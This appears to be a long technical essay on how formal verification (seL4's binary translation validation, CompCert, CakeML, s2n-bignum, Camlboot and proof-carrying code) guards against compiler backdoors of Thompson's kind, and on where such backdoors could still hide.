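seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core that its developers keep as small as possible because it runs with full control of the hardware. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists autonomous aircraft, electric cars and national security systems among its uses. In 2009 the developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification, but they still relied on GCC to translate that code correctly. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, gives two reasons for going further: ordinary compiler bugs and Thompson's attack. In January 2021 someone asked on the project's mailing list how seL4 could be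 safe if the C compiler contained a backdoor. Gernot Heiser replied that the compiler was not part of the trusted computing base.

The seL4 developers check the compiled kernel by translation validation. They let GCC compile the kernel as usual, then prove that that particular binary behaves as the source requires. A bug or backdoor in GCC matters only if it changed the kernel's behaviour, and in that case the proof should fail.

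### From two programs to two sets of graphs

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, describe how they did this for Arm processors. They translated the source and the binary into the same simple language and compared the results:

1. A parser turns the C source into a mathematical model in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The earlier proof of the kernel is about this same model.
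2. Another tool turns each function in the model into a control-flow graph, a diagram of its steps and branches. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the graphs are faithful to the model.
3. GCC and the linker produce the binary from the same C source.
4. A decompiler in a second theorem prover, HOL4, works out what the machine instructions of each function do, using a detailed model of the Arm processor. It also proves that its description of each function is accurate.
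5. A converter turns these descriptions into control-flow graphs.
6. SMT solvers, which are automatic logic solvers, help to check each function's binary graph against its C graph.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the decompiler with a function that averages two numbers by calculating `(i + j) / 2`. GCC turned it into three instructions:

`add r0, r1, r0`

`lsr r0, r0, #1`

`bx lr`

Here r0 and r1 are registers, the processor's own small stores for numbers. The first instruction adds them, the second moves the bits of the sum one place to the right, which halves it, and the third returns to the caller. The decompiler proves a small theorem about each instruction from the processor model, combines the theorems, and obtains

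avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1,

where >>> 1 stands for the shift to the right. The final theorem contains the instructions' actual numeric codes, so it is about the bytes in the file.

If the sum of the two numbers is too large to fit into 32 bits, the function returns the wrong average. The C function and the binary both have this bug, so they would still match. Translation validation shows only that the binary does what the source does, and the earlier proof has to show that the source is correct.

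The shared model in step 1 also solves the problem with hax, whose model of Rust addition left out what happens in a release build. If the seL4 model similarly misrepresented C, the binary would behave differently from the model and the comparison would fail. Sewell and colleagues point out that neither GCC nor the model has to follow the C standard, as long as the two match on this kernel.

### When a binary function matches its source

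One program refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, states the condition for a pair of functions. It refers to the calling convention, the rules for which register or part of memory holds each argument and result. Slightly simplified, the condition is:

**If** the binary function starts with the C function's arguments in the agreed places, both start with the same memory contents, and the C function does not reach an error,

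**then** the binary function also reaches no error, leaves the same result in the agreed place, and ends with the same memory contents as the source function.

The binary function must also preserve the registers that its caller relies on. The C standard allows compilers to assume that programs never make errors such as following a null pointer or letting a signed integer overflow. The earlier proof showed that seL4 doesn't make these errors.

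An SMT solver takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make all of them true. The checking tool uses the solver to look for a starting state that satisfies the "if" part and breaks the "then" part. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the functions match.

Loops take more work to check because a solver can't follow an unlimited number of iterations. For example, a C function might multiply x by n by adding x to a total n times, counting up from 0 to n. The compiler might make the binary count down from n to 0 instead, which saves a register. The calling convention passes x in r0 and n in r1 and returns the result in r0.

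| | C function | Binary function |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | s := 0, i := 0 | r2 := 0 |
| Continue while | i ≠ n | r1 ≠ 0 |
| In each round | s := s + x, i := i + 1 | r2 := r2 + r0, r1 := r1 − 1 |
| After the loop | return s | r0 := r2, return |

The tool needs a relation between the two sets of variables that is true every time both functions reach the loop test. Here it is

r0 = x, r2 = s, r1 = n − i.

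The proof is by induction:

- At the first test, r2 and s are both 0, and r1 = n = n − 0.
- If the relation is true at one test and the loop continues, it is true at the next. Both totals grow by x, and r1 − 1 = n − (i + 1).
- Both loops stop after the same number of rounds, because n − i is 0 exactly when i = n.
- After the last round, the binary copies r2 into r0, and r2 = s, so both functions return the same number.

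This covers all of the more than four billion possible values of n. If a loop always runs the same small number of times, the tool can write out every round instead of using induction.

Spinale distinguishes a search phase, which finds relations like this one, from a check phase, which proves them. The search can rely on guesses because a wrong guess fails the check. In 2013, the induction succeeded for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops with the first candidate that passed a quick test. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and one took 84.

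When one function calls another, the tool assumes that the source and compiled versions of the called function give equal results for equal inputs. It can therefore check the kernel one function at a time.

### Results on Arm and RISC-V

An unmodified GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel's C source, about 9,500 lines, into 11,736 instructions at optimisation level 1. At this level GCC applies a moderate set of optimisations to speed up the code. Sewell and colleagues also tried level 2, the usual setting for fast code.

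| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Decompiling the binary took another six to eight hours. Of the 26 pairs the tool abandoned at level 1, 21 were functions that control the hardware directly, which the proof of the source had also left out. Two more contained such operations, and three were start-up functions with nested loops. The researchers therefore had a proof for every function the earlier work had verified. Neither project covered the kernel's assembly routines.

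In most of the 18 failures at level 2, GCC had rearranged loops so thoroughly that the tool could not find corresponding points in the two versions. These failures do not suggest that the compiled code was wrong. Staying at level 1 made the kernel 15 to 20 per cent slower, depending on the system call (a request from a program to the kernel).

The researchers found no compiler bugs in the binary, but they found small mismatches between GCC and their model of C. For example, GCC may assume that a program never uses one piece of memory for two incompatible types of data. The model didn't include this rule, which a kernel occasionally has to break because it reuses memory for new purposes. They added the rule to the model, with exceptions for a few operations. They also made small changes to the kernel's source, such as using 32-bit numbers in some places where GCC would have chosen a shorter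 type and left gaps in memory.

Extending the method to 64-bit processors was hard because solvers had to rule out far more possible values. In May 2021, Heiser announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that a team around Matthew Brecknell and Zoltan Kocsis had done it for RISC-V, an open processor design. No other 64-bit design had an operating-system kernel with a comparable proof. The team replaced the Arm model with a RISC-V model. *Proving compilation correctness*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, attributes the RISC-V model to the research institute SRI.

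The method doesn't yet work for C programs in general. In 2013 the parser rejected many uses of function pointers and programs that took the address of a local variable. Sewell and colleagues had hoped to try the method on other open-source projects, but these tended to break the C standard in minor ways that GCC accepts and the parser did not.

### Why not CompCert

The developers could instead have used CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Matthew Fernandez adapted seL4 by hand so that CompCert could compile it.

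The two proofs were difficult to join. The seL4 proof uses the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, CompCert's uses Coq, and each has its own model of C. In a talk about their work, Sewell and colleagues listed the differences between the models: they disagree about what counts as valid C, they treat pointers differently, and CompCert's memory model is more abstract. These differences matter because kernel code sometimes deliberately breaks the rules of C to control the machine. CompCert's theorem would guarantee that the binary matches the source's meaning in CompCert's model, but seL4 was verified using the other model. Someone would have had to prove that the two meanings agree for seL4, and repeat that proof for any other program verified in the same way. Comparing the source model directly with the binary takes a similar amount of work and allows any compiler.

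Heiser gave other reasons when a reader asked about CompCert on his blog, microkerneldude. He wrote that CompCert produces a significantly slower kernel than GCC and that industry prefers GCC. He also said that the part of CompCert that reads the source text was unverified and could cause errors. Another reader replied that CompCert's developers had since verified that part, so this objection was much weaker by 2021. The argument about speed is reasonable, though the binary proof also slows the kernel because it requires optimisation level 1. The mismatch between the models seems the strongest reason, since a faster CompCert would not remove it.

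### What happens to a compiler backdoor

Suppose that an attacker has infected GCC with a backdoor of Thompson's kind that recognises seL4 instead of login. Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they do, a token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Imagine a kernel function that checks capabilities. In the C source,

allowed(c, op) = 1 if and only if capability c permits operation op.

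In the infected binary,

allowed(c, op) = 1 if and only if capability c permits operation op, or m = k,

where m is a value in memory that the calling program can choose and k is the attacker's secret number.

The tool uses the solver to search for a case in which both functions start with the same arguments and memory but give different results. Any capability that does not permit the operation, together with m = k, is such a case. The comparison with k is part of the formula, so the solver doesn't have to try values of m one by one, as a tester would.

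A cleverer attacker could store only a hash of k, so that the solver couldn't find the secret value, but the function still wouldn't pass the check. The tool accepts a pair only if the solver proves that no difference exists, and a sound solver can't prove this when a difference exists. If the solver stops without an answer, the function still has no proof.

The attacker would do better to put the backdoor in a function that the tool already can't handle. No proof failed at level 1, so a new failure would stand out. At level 2, the proofs of 18 functions failed, and a backdoor in one of them would not change the list of failures. The developers would have to explain every failure before they could learn much about those functions from the result.

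Unlike diverse double-compiling, this method doesn't require a second compiler or even the source of the first. It would work even if everyone used the same infected GCC. It would also expose a swap of source files like the one at SolarWinds, as long as the C parser read the genuine file, because the binary would then contain behaviour absent from the proved source. However, diverse double-compiling can clear a compiler binary for every later use, whereas a translation proof covers only one kernel binary. A new kernel version or a different compiler setting produces a new binary, which needs its own proof.

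### Where an attacker could still hide

The omitted code is the most obvious place to hide a backdoor. In 2013 the kernel included about 600 lines of handwritten assembly. The seL4 project also lists the boot code and cache-management code among the parts that may still contain faults, and relies on careful manual review of them. Reviewers who read only the source would miss a change made by an infected assembler. But they could compare the assembly with the binary by hand, because there are only a few hundred lines and most correspond to a single instruction.

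The boot code is a particularly good target because it runs first. The altered strip in the NixOS experiment placed its code at the start of each program. A version adapted to kernels could place its code ahead of the boot code, where it would run before the functions that the tool compares and could change them in memory.

An attacker can also leave the checked binary alone and install another one. The 2013 proof covers the kernel file on disk. Sewell and colleagues had to assume that the kernel is correctly arranged in memory at startup, and they named loading as possible future work. A compromised download server or boot loader could supply a different kernel after the check. Pinning the hash of the checked binary would prevent this only if the user's machine verified the hash each time it started. A reproducible build would help, since anyone who built the same bytes from the source could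 rely on the existing proof without running the tool.

The project checks the binary against the C source using Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, all of which are themselves compiled programs. An infected GCC that recognised Z3's source could build a copy that reports no difference whenever a query involves the attacker's secret number. In 2013 the checking tool ran Z3 on each query for two seconds and used SONOLAR only if Z3 had not returned a result, so a compromised Z3 alone would have been enough to hide the backdoor.

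A defender could run every query through both solvers and build the solvers with unrelated compilers. This applies Wheeler's idea to the checker. It is easier here because the solvers only have to give the same yes-or-no answer, whereas his compilers have to reproduce a file exactly. It wasn't fully possible with the original pair, since Z3 timed out on many of the larger queries. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes another approach, repeating the result with the most dependable proof tools available.

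There were also gaps between the tools. In 2013 nobody had proved that the converter in step 5 was correct. The check phase accepted without proof how the search phase had merged called functions into their callers. These gaps are more likely to hide an honest mistake than an attack, but a malicious change to the tool could exploit them.

Some backdoors would pass the check even if all the checking tools worked correctly. Neither the C model nor the processor model includes time, so an infected compiler could create a timing leak by adding a few useless instructions that run only when a secret bit is 1. The check could also miss a backdoor in the processor, since the proof assumes that the chip behaves like the model.

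Finally, the proof covers only the kernel. In a microkernel system, device drivers, file systems and applications are separate programs, and an infected GCC could put a backdoor into each of them. The proved kernel would limit the damage, because a program can use only the capabilities it has been given. If a backdoored network driver has no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys, it can't read them directly. But a backdoored login program would still let the attacker log in, because that program decides who may log in.

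### The state of the tool in 2026

The proofs of seL4's source stay current with the kernel because the developers accept a change to the main version only if the proofs still succeed or someone updates them. The binary proof has not kept up as well, partly because the decompiler relies on guesses about how GCC arranges a function's temporary values on the stack. Sewell and colleagues changed GCC versions a few times during the original project, and each change required adjustments.

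A user, Jack Chen, reported early signs of trouble in *Graph-refine Toolset Usability Issues (for WCET analysis)*. He got errors when he ran the tool on two versions of seL4, one from October 2021, though he wasn't sure he had installed everything correctly. In September 2025, Spinale told the annual seL4 conference that the tool needed updating for changes in both seL4 and GCC. He was rewriting it with money from the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the project. He had finished the check phase and was still working on the search phase. Without the search phase, somebody would have to supply the loop relations another way.

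A year later, Spinale presented a poster on the same work. Its summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes the aim as strengthening, extending and generalising the original tool. The summary promises results but includes none, and no one seems to have announced that the search phase is finished. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives target dates for several other proofs but does not list this one.

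In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) are working out the longest time that any kernel operation can take, and they plan to use translation validation to help. Their analysis needs a limit on the number of iterations of each loop, which is much easier to prove in C than in machine code. Translation validation would carry the limits over from the C code to the RISC-V binary.

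In his March 2026 article, Heiser still wrote that translation validation takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base. This is true only of the binaries that the tool has checked, and those proofs remain valid. Someone who compiles today's seL4 with today's GCC gets a different binary and can't assume that anyone has checked it.

For 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones, there is no binary proof. In 2022 Proofcraft, a company that develops the seL4 proofs, listed this proof among the work that still needed funding. The source proof for these processors has since been completed, but Sillitoe and colleagues' overview from July 2026 shows proofs down to the binary only for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. On 64-bit Arm, the verified kernel still depends on GCC being correct and free of backdoors.

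## CompCert, CakeML and s2n-bignum: proofs that reach machine code

A translation proof like seL4's covers one binary, and every new binary needs its own. CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, has a proof that it always translates correctly, which covers every program it compiles. But an ordinary compiler produces CompCert's own binary. CakeML, a compiler for a language of the same name, avoids this problem by calculating its own machine code inside a theorem prover. The cryptographic library s2n-bignum doesn't rely on a compiler, because its developers write the assembly by hand and prove theorems about the resulting bytes.

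### What CompCert's theorem covers

Xavier Leroy and others wrote most of CompCert as mathematical functions in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes S ⇓ B when program S runs with observable behaviour B, meaning its input and output and whether it finishes. If the compiler, Comp, turns source S into code C, the theorem is

if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B is not an error, then C ⇓ B.

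The theorem means that if CompCert accepts a program, the compiled code behaves as the source does. It doesn't cover source programs that make errors such as reading past the end of an array, and a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. But if someone has proved that the source is free of such errors and meets a specification, the compiled code meets the specification too. For example, a login program proved to accept only the right password would still do so after compilation.

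CompCert's manual describes 15 passes between C and assembly, each with its own proof. Some passes combine unverified code with a verified check. In the version Leroy describes, for example, unverified code assigned values to the processor's few registers. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register, so a verified checker examined the assignment and stopped the compilation if two values clashed. If someone tampered with the source of the unverified code, the worst result would be a slow program or an error message.

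Tests suggest that the proof is worth having. The CompCert manual quotes Yang and colleagues, who had reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no case in which the early 2011 version generated wrong code.

On 64-bit Arm processors, CompCert's code is about 10 per cent slower than GCC's at optimisation level 1, which matters a lot in cryptography. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Last Mile*, noted that developers could in theory compile verified C libraries such as HACL* with CompCert, but in practice needed GCC or Clang to make them fast enough. CompCert is a realistic choice where safety matters more than speed. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use for control software in nuclear plants, where the developers avoid every CompCert extension that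 has no proof.

### The route to CompCert's own binary

CompCert's theorem is about functions in Rocq, and a C programmer runs a binary. The route from one to the other, and on to the programmer's own binary, is as follows:

1. Rocq checks the proof about the compiler's functions.
2. Rocq's extraction tool removes the proofs and translates the functions into the programming language OCaml.
3. The build adds OCaml code that people wrote by hand, including the code that prints assembly instructions.
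4. The OCaml compiler turns all of this into the CompCert binary.
5. CompCert translates a C program into assembly.
6. An ordinary assembler and linker turn the assembly into a binary.

According to the CompCert manual, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms are verified. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the rest in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* and found bugs. In a variant of CompCert for the KVX processor, the printing code wrote `and` where the verified part had chosen `nand`, which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, an unverified routine for copying memory could produce wrong code on four kinds of processor without any warning.

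An attacker could do the same on purpose. Changing one line of the printing code would alter every program that used a certain instruction, and Rocq would still accept the proof. A reviewer could at least see the changed line in the source.

CompCert relies on an assembler and linker from outside the project, and a backdoor in either would leave no trace in CompCert's source. For some processors, the company AbsInt sells Valex, a tool that compares the finished binary with CompCert's output. Researchers have also built CompCertELF, a version of CompCert with a verified assembler for x86 processors.

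### A backdoor in the OCaml compiler

The OCaml compiler is self-hosting, so a trusting-trust attack could start there. Suppose an attacker has infected an OCaml binary with a backdoor that recognises two things, the source of the OCaml compiler and CompCert's printing code. The attack would then run like this:

| Step | Tool in use | Clean source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infected OCaml | OCaml compiler | Infected OCaml |
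| 2 | Infected OCaml | CompCert, after extraction | Infected CompCert |
| 3 | Infected CompCert | Verified login program in C | Login program with a second password |

The proofs of login and CompCert both remain valid. In the nuclear project, Rocq rechecks CompCert's proof each time someone builds the compiler from source. This wouldn't help, because the recheck happens in step 1 of the route and the attack happens in step 4. The verified check on registers wouldn't help either, because the infected OCaml compiler also compiles that check and could leave it out.

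Leroy recognized early that the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler were among the things CompCert's users have to trust, though he was thinking of bugs rather than sabotage. He hoped that a verified compiler for a small OCaml-like language would one day let CompCert help compile itself.

*Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) presents a verified replacement for Rocq's extraction tool. According to *Misquoted No More* (2026), it translates Rocq functions into Malfunction, an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler. The rest of the OCaml compiler still has to turn Malfunction into machine code, and a backdoor there could alter the program.

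### Camlboot's check of the OCaml binaries

Instead of verifying the OCaml compiler, one can check that its binary matches its source. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) describes Camlboot, a project that did this for OCaml 4.07.1, released in 2018.

The OCaml source archive contains prebuilt binaries of the compiler and of ocamllex, which generates code that splits source text into words and symbols. Both are bytecode, which runs on a program called ocamlrun rather than directly on a processor. Because ocamlrun is written in C, anyone can build it without OCaml. The two bytecode files are where a self-copying backdoor could hide.

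Camlboot builds OCaml without them:

1. A simple compiler, written in Scheme, handles a small part of OCaml.
2. It compiles an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly, for nearly all of OCaml. The interpreter is written in the small part that the simple compiler understands.
3. The interpreter runs the source of OCaml's official compiler, which compiles OCaml again.
4. The resulting compiler produces new copies of the two bytecode files, to compare with the official ones.

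Each of the two new programs has only about 3,000 lines, and the final version took about two person-months to write. But the official compiler ran 27,500 times slower through the interpreter than it does normally, and the first complete build took 30 hours. The team reduced this to under four hours, mainly by using the interpreted compiler to compile the interpreter and by running jobs in parallel.

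The new files matched the official ones bit for bit. This is Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, with the chain of simple tools as the second compiler. Courant and colleagues conclude that they proved there was no trusting-trust attack. This conclusion is a little too strong because their build started from ready-made binaries of GCC and Guile, and GCC also compiled ocamlrun for the official build. A backdoor in GCC that recognised ocamlrun could in principle have affected both builds. But it would have had to produce the same infected files from two very different builds, which seems very unlikely.

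The result applies to one version of OCaml. From version 4.08, OCaml uses Menhir, a tool that is itself written in OCaml, which makes the path longer. In 2022 the team left later versions for future work. Anyone who builds CompCert with a newer OCaml needs a new check.

### How CakeML compiles itself inside HOL4

CakeML's developers keep outside compilers away from the step in which their compiler becomes machine code. The language is a subset of Standard ML, a relative of OCaml, and *Misquoted No More* lists six kinds of processor that the compiler supports. *Computational Logic* (2017) outlines how the developers solved what it calls a chicken-and-egg problem. In more detail, the method works as follows:

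1. The developers write the compiler as a mathematical function c in HOL4. For any program p, c(p) is a list of bytes of machine code.
2. They prove that, for every program p that the compiler accepts, the code c(p) behaves as p does.
3. A tool translates c into a CakeML program, P, and proves that P calculates c.
4. HOL4 works out what c(P) is and proves the theorem c(P) = b, where b is an actual list of bytes.
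5. The theorem from step 2 holds for every program, so it holds for P. It follows that the machine code b calculates c, which means that b is a correct binary of the compiler.

Step 4 is unusual because HOL4 evaluates c(P) by proving what it equals. For a small example, suppose someone defines double(n) = n + n in a prover. The definition gives double(3) = 3 + 3, and arithmetic gives 3 + 3 = 6, so the prover obtains the theorem double(3) = 6. An ordinary program would calculate the same number without proving anything. Evaluating c(P) takes vastly more steps, and every step goes through HOL4's kernel, the small part of the prover that can create theorems.

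In place of the chain of binaries that Thompson's backdoor needs, bₙ₊₁ = bₙ(S), CakeML has

b = c(P),

where c is a function in logic and not a binary that someone once compiled. There is no earlier CakeML binary for a backdoor to come from. An infected GCC or OCaml has nothing to do in this calculation either, because HOL4 applies the definition of c directly.

The developers could have saved time by giving up this protection. Kumar's lecture *CakeML* describes a faster method, available in the prover Isabelle. Isabelle prints the function as ordinary code, an outside compiler compiles and runs it, and Isabelle reads back the answer. This produces no proof, so the user must add the answer as an axiom. If CakeML's developers had computed c(P) this way, an infected outside compiler could have returned bytes containing a backdoor, and the prover would have accepted them as the value of c(P).

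### What CakeML still takes on trust

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that Kumar divides the trusted computing base into formal models, such as the model of the processor; parts of the system without a model, such as the linker and the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs.

The linker matters because b is a list of bytes in a prover. To run it, someone has to write it to disk and join it to code that can read and write files, and an infected tool could add something at this point. CakeML also offers the finished compiler as a download, and an attacker who controlled the server could replace it. Users can detect either change by checking whether their file contains exactly the bytes b.

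A backdoor in the prover would be worse. HOL4 is written in ML, so some ML compiler produced its binary. If that compiler was infected, it could have built a HOL4 that gives the wrong answer to one question. When asked for c(P), it would announce

c(P) = b′,

where b′ is the compiler with a backdoor. The definitions and the proof scripts would all be clean, and the log would end with a theorem that b′ is correct.

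CakeML is easier to cross-check than most software because the function c gives exactly one value for P. Two provers that haven't been subverted must therefore produce the same bytes. A sceptic could build HOL4 with two unrelated ML compilers and compare the bytes the two builds produce. Isabelle's faster method would also be useful, because a result used only as a cross-check doesn't need a proof.

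### Attacks on the proof checker

Every verified program depends on a proof checker, which can accept false proofs even if no infected compiler has tampered with it. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people find about one critical bug a year in Coq. One of these bugs let users prove a false statement by defining a data type with more than 255 cases. Someone could use that false statement to prove that a backdoored program is correct.

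Monniaux and Boulmé aren't very worried about this for CompCert. They think it highly unlikely that someone would exploit such a bug by accident in a way that escapes both reviewers and tests, and they assume that CompCert's designers wouldn't do it on purpose. This is a fair argument about mistakes, but xz shows that a project can acquire a malicious maintainer. A long proof is also a good place to hide something, because a reviewer who trusts the checker may read it less carefully than ordinary code.

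Coq has options that switch off some of its checks, and one of them lets a four-line file prove a false statement. A separate program, coqchk, lists where a project has used these options. CompCert doesn't use the one that allows such a false proof.

HOL Light, the prover behind s2n-bignum, has a simpler design. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) puts its kernel at a few hundred lines. Theorems have their own OCaml type, and OCaml's rules let only the kernel create values of that type. Anyone can therefore write new proof methods without risking an invalid theorem, as long as OCaml enforces its rules.

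That condition is weaker than it sounds, because proof scripts in HOL Light are ordinary OCaml code, and OCaml has a function, `Obj.magic`, that makes the language treat a value of one type as another. A malicious script could use this function to create a "theorem" without going through the kernel. A reviewer could search the script for the function's name, but an infected OCaml could bypass the kernel without leaving any text there.

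Candle addresses both problems. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and two colleagues presented it in 2022 as a verified version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML instead of OCaml. They proved that every theorem the prover's machine code produces is valid in the prover's logic. A prover of this kind has to compile and run its users' scripts while it is running, so compiling its kernel was not enough. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues extended CakeML and its proofs to support this run-time compilation, as they describe in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023).

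With Candle, a user no longer has to trust OCaml, but still has to trust HOL4's binary, because HOL4 checked the proof of Candle. Using Candle to check the proofs about itself wouldn't remove the need for trust. As *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out, a bug in a prover might let it prove that it has no bugs, and a backdoor might do the same.

That paper comes from the Metamath Zero project, which tries to make the checker small enough for a person to inspect and to verify it down to x86 machine code. This resembles what Guix did with its seed. The large provers can stay as they are if they write out their proofs in full for a tiny checker to check. An infected prover would then be harmless, because it could not produce a valid proof of a false statement.

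### s2n-bignum's proofs about bytes

s2n-bignum contains arithmetic on large numbers for cryptography, written in assembly for Arm and x86 processors. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses it in its implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, count 615 routines with 1,013 proved properties. The proofs take up 860,000 lines of HOL Light.

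A small example shows what such a theorem says. These two Arm instructions double the number in register x0 and add one:

`add x0, x0, x0`

`add x0, x0, #1`

An assembler turns them into eight bytes, and the theorem is about those bytes.

| Part of the theorem | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The processor is about to run the code at address a, and x0 = n |
| Code | Memory holds `00 00 00 8b 00 04 00 91` from address a |
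| Postcondition | The processor has reached address a + 8, and x0 = 2n + 1 |
| Frame condition | Nothing has changed except x0 and the processor's position in the code |

(x0 is a 64-bit register, so it keeps only the lowest 64 bits of 2n + 1.) To prove the theorem, HOL Light looks up the first four bytes in a model of the processor, which shows that they set x0 to 2n and move execution to a + 4. The next four set x0 to 2n + 1 and move execution to a + 8. In general, a theorem of this kind states that every possible run from a state that meets the precondition reaches a state that meets the other conditions. It has to cover every possible run because some x86 instructions leave parts of the result unspecified.

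If an infected assembler adds an instruction that copies x0 to a place where the attacker can read it, the code becomes twelve bytes long and writes to memory. The frame condition forbids that write, so the proof fails. The assembler is therefore not part of the trusted computing base, though it is for CompCert.

This kind of proof also works on compiled code. In *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA*, Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025) compiled ChaCha20 with GCC into 847 instructions and proved that the main loop's encryption step matches a mathematical description. The proof doesn't require trusting GCC, but it covers only that part of the binary and relies on the solver Z3.

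### Proofs about timing and faster routines

CompCert's theorem doesn't cover running time, so it can't rule out timing leaks that a compiler may introduce. No compiler can invalidate a proof about the final instructions, because those instructions aren't compiled again. In 2025, Mazzucato and colleagues extended s2n-bignum's logic to cover statements that compare two runs of a program.

They illustrate the problem with a routine that compares a secret key with some data, one piece at a time, and stops at the first difference. The longer it runs, the more pieces matched, so an attacker can work out the key piece by piece. A safe version always checks the whole key before reporting whether there was a difference. The property to prove is roughly that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same steps and use the same memory addresses. The team proved this for several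 s2n-bignum routines, including one that copies a number and one for modular inversion, a kind of division.

The theorem still depends on a model of what an attacker can observe. Barthe explains that in the usual model, the attacker sees which way each branch goes and which addresses the program uses, and in some versions also the operands of instructions whose speed varies. The theorem would not cover a processor that leaked secrets in another way.

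The two runs being compared can also come from different programs. The fastest routines in s2n-bignum are hard to verify because their instructions are ordered for speed rather than readability. The team therefore verified slower, clearer versions and proved that the fast ones give the same results.

### Linking a proved routine into a program

A routine of this kind runs only when another program calls it, usually a C program translated by an ordinary compiler. The theorem applies only if the caller meets the precondition, for example by passing the address of a large enough area of memory. An infected compiler could make the caller violate the precondition or, more simply, add code that sends the secret key to the attacker after the routine has finished, and the theorem about the routine would still be true.

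The linker or the loader can also direct the call to other code, as happened to `RSA_public_decrypt` in the xz attack. The proved routine would then be in memory but would not run.

Users can at least check whether the finished program contains the proved bytes, which is much easier than checking a whole compiled program against its source. If a routine refers to data elsewhere, they have to allow for the addresses that the linker fills in. But this check wouldn't detect an attack like the one on NixOS by Malka and colleagues, whose altered strip tool left each program's original instructions unchanged. Every proved routine would pass the check even though the attacker controlled the program from the moment it started.

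The three designs therefore leave different openings for a backdoored tool:

| Backdoored tool | Program compiled by CompCert | CakeML's own binary | s2n-bignum routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler that built the prover | Can change the program, because OCaml also builds CompCert | Can make the prover output altered bytes and a false theorem | Can hide a change to the bytes, but not make one |
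| Assembler | Can change the program | Can change the bytes if someone uses it to package them | Makes the proof fail |
| Linker or strip | Can change the program | Can change the bytes | Can change the bytes or add code around them |

The first row shows a strength of s2n-bignum. Its assembler produces the bytes and its prover only checks them, so an attacker would have to subvert both and make the false proof fit the altered code. With CakeML, one subverted prover is enough, unless someone repeats the calculation with another prover.

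### Proof-carrying code

All these proofs take place on the developers' side. A user who downloads the result has to trust that someone ran the checker and that nobody changed the file afterwards. George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, moves the check to the user. The sender supplies a binary C together with a proof π, and the recipient's computer runs the program only if a checker confirms that

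π proves that C meets the recipient's policy.

Leroy notes that the recipient then has to trust only the checker, not the sender or the compiler. If an infected compiler, linker or download server makes the binary break the policy, no valid proof can exist. A signature gives no such protection, as the SolarWinds attack showed.

How much protection this gives depends on the policy. In proof-carrying code, the policy is typically memory safety, because a compiler can produce such proofs automatically. A login program that accepts a second password can still be memory-safe, so Thompson's backdoor would pass the check. To exclude it, the recipient would have to require a proof that the program accepts only the right passwords, and someone would have to write that proof.

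The recipient also needs a checker, which is another binary they have to trust. *QED at Large* describes how Appel and colleagues tried in 2003 to find out how small a checker for proof-carrying machine code could be. A small checker is easier to read in full, and a cautious recipient could even write their own.
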